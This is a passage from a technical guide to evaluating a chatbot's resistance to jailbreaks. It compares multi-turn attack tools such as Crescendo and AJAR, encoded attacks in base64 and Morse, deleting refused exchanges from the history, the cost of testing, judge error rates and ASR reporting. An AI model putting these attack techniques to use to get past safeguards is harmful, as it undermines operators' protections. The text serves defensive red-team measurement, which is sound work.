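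An adaptive attacker avoids the problem of outdated messages, but its results are harder to repeat. Dou and Yang ran Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B with both AJAR and PyRIT, using the same 200 HarmBench behaviours and the same turn budget. AJAR elicited 91.0% of the behaviours and PyRIT 87.5%. The two programs disagreed on 37 behaviours, of which 22 worked only with AJAR and 15 only with PyRIT. Dou and Yang conclude that AJAR reproduces Crescendo more effectively, but if the programs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

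The target always picked its most probable reply, so the disagreements must have come from the attacking side. A developer who switched from one program to the other between two versions of a model could mistake this variation for a change in safety. To compare versions, the developer should keep the attacker model, its instructions and its software the same, and run each attack more than once.

The attacker's control over the conversation history also matters. AJAR can delete a failed exchange from what the target reads. It obtained 47 behaviours that the original X-Teaming program missed, after deleting at least one exchange in 36 of those cases. The original program obtained 25 that AJAR missed. The owner should test the chatbot with deletion only if the shop's app or API lets customers edit the conversation.

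The suite should also run the chatbot with the tools it has in the shop. When Dou and Yang gave the target simulated tools, Crescendo's success rate fell from 91.0% to 78.0% and X-Teaming's from 76.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up of a conversation. ActorAttack's rate rose from 51.0% to 56.0%, which could easily be chance.

Recorded conversations are better for comparing versions, as long as someone checks whether the later messages still make sense and counts broken conversations separately from refusals. An adaptive attacker is better for finding weaknesses that nobody has recorded yet.

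### The cost of testing 100 behaviours

The number of calls to the target model is roughly

calls = behaviours × forms × versions × interactions × repeats

where forms are ways of writing the text, such as plain, base64 and homoglyphs, and versions are the harmful request and its harmless match. The next table applies this to 100 behaviours.

| Test | Calculation | Calls to the target |
|---|---|---|
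| One plain message | 100 | 100 |
| Ten interactions | 100 × 10 | up to 1,000 |
| Seven forms, harmful and harmless | 100 × 7 × 2 | 1,400 |
| Seven forms, harmful and harmless, ten interactions | 100 × 7 × 2 × 10 | up to 14,000 |
| The same, repeated five times | 100 × 7 × 2 × 10 × 5 | up to 70,000 |

Even 14,000 calls would cover only conversations that stay in one form. If the attacker can choose any of the seven forms for each of ten messages, each behaviour has 7¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 282 million.

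The table uses "up to" because an attacker can stop after the first success. If each call has an independent 20% chance of success, the attacker makes 4.5 calls per behaviour on average before succeeding or reaching the limit of ten. With a 1% chance, the average is 9.6, so a safer model takes more calls to test.

The count also leaves out the attacker model and the judge. If each writes one reply for every call to the target, the 14,000 calls become 42,000. Calls in long conversations also cost more, because the target rereads the history each time. If every message and reply is 200 tokens long, the target reads 2,000 tokens for ten separate messages and 20,000 for ten messages in one conversation. Some providers charge less for text that the model has just read, which reduces the difference in cost.

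### Sampling the combinations

The owner can run the cheaper tests in full and sample the expensive combinations. The 1,400 single messages already include the 100 plain ones. Ten plain interactions for each of 100 behaviours add up to 1,000 calls. For conversations in code, the owner could draw 20 behaviours at random from across the harm categories and test three encodings, with harmful and harmless versions:

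20 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 1,200

The whole plan takes at most 3,600 calls, about a quarter of the 14,000 needed for every combination.

Sampling makes the results less precise. If no attack works on any of 20 randomly chosen behaviours, the same test could still succeed on up to 14% of all behaviours (95% upper bound), compared with 3% for a sample of 100. A sample of 20 is therefore enough to detect a common weakness but not to show that a rare one is absent.

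The single-message results can help the owner choose the three encodings. If the chatbot can't read Morse code, a ten-message conversation in Morse code will mostly produce misunderstandings. A better choice is an encoding that the chatbot can read but in which it usually refuses requests, because a conversation might change its answer. The owner should still pick one encoding at random, in case the single-message test missed something, and repeat the decoding test for each new version of the chatbot.

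For the harmless conversations, the owner could have a model play a customer who discusses the novel's clues at length but never wants the ending. The test would then measure how often the chatbot interrupts an innocent conversation on the same subject as the attacks. A goal such as asking about opening hours is less useful because it gives an attacker model no refusal to overcome.

### What the report should state

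Someone who reads only "ASR: 12%" can't tell what the owner tested. The following entries, with invented results, would make the figure easier to interpret.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempt budget | Up to ten messages per behaviour, no restarts, one run |
| Judge | Named model and version; agreed with staff on 91 of 100 replies, including 40 from conversations |
| History | The chatbot and its filter read the whole conversation; the attacker could not delete messages |
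| Readability | The chatbot decoded 96 of 100 base64 messages and 12 of 100 in Morse code |
| Harmless requests | The chatbot refused 4% in plain text and 35% in base64 |
| Results by attack | Successes and total attempts for each attack and encoding |

The budget should include repeats of the same conversation. With the scripts unchanged between trials, 26.6% of MultiBreak's conversations worked on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in one trial, 66.5% in at least one of five and 77.9% in at least one of ten, according to a GPT judge. A report that gave only the ten-trial figure would make the model look about three times as vulnerable as one that gave only the single-trial figure.

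The report should also include how well the judge performed on the target model. Song and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts and found that neither was consistently better. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard matched the human verdicts 92.6% of the time and the GPT judge 45.6%. On replies from GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT judge matched them 91.3% of the time and Llama Guard 79.2%. In a test of GPT-5 on CoSafe, an older set of conversations, the ASR was 0.6% with one judge and 51.9% with the other.

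An owner who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the earlier formula for the reported ASR to estimate the true rate:

p = (reported ASR − f) / (s − f)

If the judge catches 90% of harmful replies (s) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (f), a reported ASR of 12% gives an estimated true ASR of 8.2%. The correction is unreliable when the reported rate is close to f. It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of attack, so the owner should measure s and f separately for encoded replies and conversations. By default, garak calculates 95% confidence intervals that allow for detector errors if it has those error rates and at least 30 results.

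Under "History", the report should list which messages the filter can read as well as which ones the chatbot can. If the attacker deletes a refused message from the chatbot's input, the shop's server may still have a copy that the filter can read. A test that hides the message from both could underestimate the real product's protection. If the filter reads only the newest message, the report should include that.

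Each encoding's ASR should appear beside its readability and the two refusal rates behind the harm gap.

An average over all attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a suite makes 100 attempts with each of five attack types. If four types never work and the fifth works 60% of the time, the overall ASR is only 12%, but an attacker would use the fifth. By default, garak summarises a group of probes by its lowest score, and its documentation advises against averages because they hide information.

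A suite should also report results separately for each harm category, because a defence may protect some categories better than others. One defence reduced MultiBreak's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 71.0% to 19.4%. With that defence and another one, attacks involving computer intrusion became some of the least successful, while requests for risky medical, legal or financial advice remained among the most successful.

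### Cisco's 15-point threshold

Cisco proposes that developers review a model when the gap between its single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates exceeds 15 percentage points. A fixed threshold has some appeal because developers would have to investigate a larger gap before release and couldn't choose a more convenient threshold after seeing the results.

But the gap between two test results doesn't measure the level of risk. A model with rates of 60% and 70% would pass, while one with rates of 2% and 18% would need a review. In Cisco's own results, only Claude Opus 4.5, of the nine model settings listed earlier, had a gap below 15 points in either direction. If the rule counts only gaps where the multi-turn rate is higher, it flags five of the nine settings and misses all three Nova models, two of which complied with more than 60% of single-turn attacks.

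The number of attempts allowed can also determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. In the GPT-5.4 calculation, ten independent attempts could open a gap of more than 21 points even if conversation history had no effect. The developer could reduce the gap by allowing fewer attempts. The threshold therefore needs a fixed number of attempts, and both tests need the same behaviours and judge. Ideally, a third test would give the attacker the same number of attempts in separate chats.

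With only 100 behaviours, chance can also affect the measured gap. If the rates are 15% and 30% and the two tests use independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 11 points either way. Using the same behaviours in both tests would usually reduce that margin.

Fifteen points is a reasonable threshold for reading the conversations to find out what went wrong, but it shouldn't be a pass mark. The developer also needs a limit on the higher of the two success rates, and a much stricter one for behaviours where a single success could do serious harm.

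### Single-turn tests as a regression check

Plain single-turn tests are still useful as regression tests, which software developers run after every change to check that what used to work still does. A set of 100 plain requests suits this job because it is quick to run and stays the same from one version to the next. If the new version of the chatbot names the murderer when asked directly, the owner can find the fault without an adaptive attacker.

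The owner should compare the versions behaviour by behaviour, keeping the reply settings and judge the same because changing either could alter the verdicts. Suppose the verdict changes on six of the 100 requests, and all six go from refusal to compliance. If the update had made no real difference, all six changes would go in that direction only once in 64 times (0.5⁶). The change is therefore worth investigating, even though the overall compliance rate has risen by just six points.

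Single-turn tests also supply the plain-text baseline for the encoded and multi-turn results.

A fixed set becomes less useful when developers train on it, so the owner should keep some requests private and replace others from time to time. The owner can also add successful attacks from the adaptive tests, as recorded conversations or flattened into single messages. The owner could run the cheap set after every change, the encoded set with its harmless matches before each release, and the adaptive attacker before major releases or whenever the chatbot gets a new model, tool or filter.
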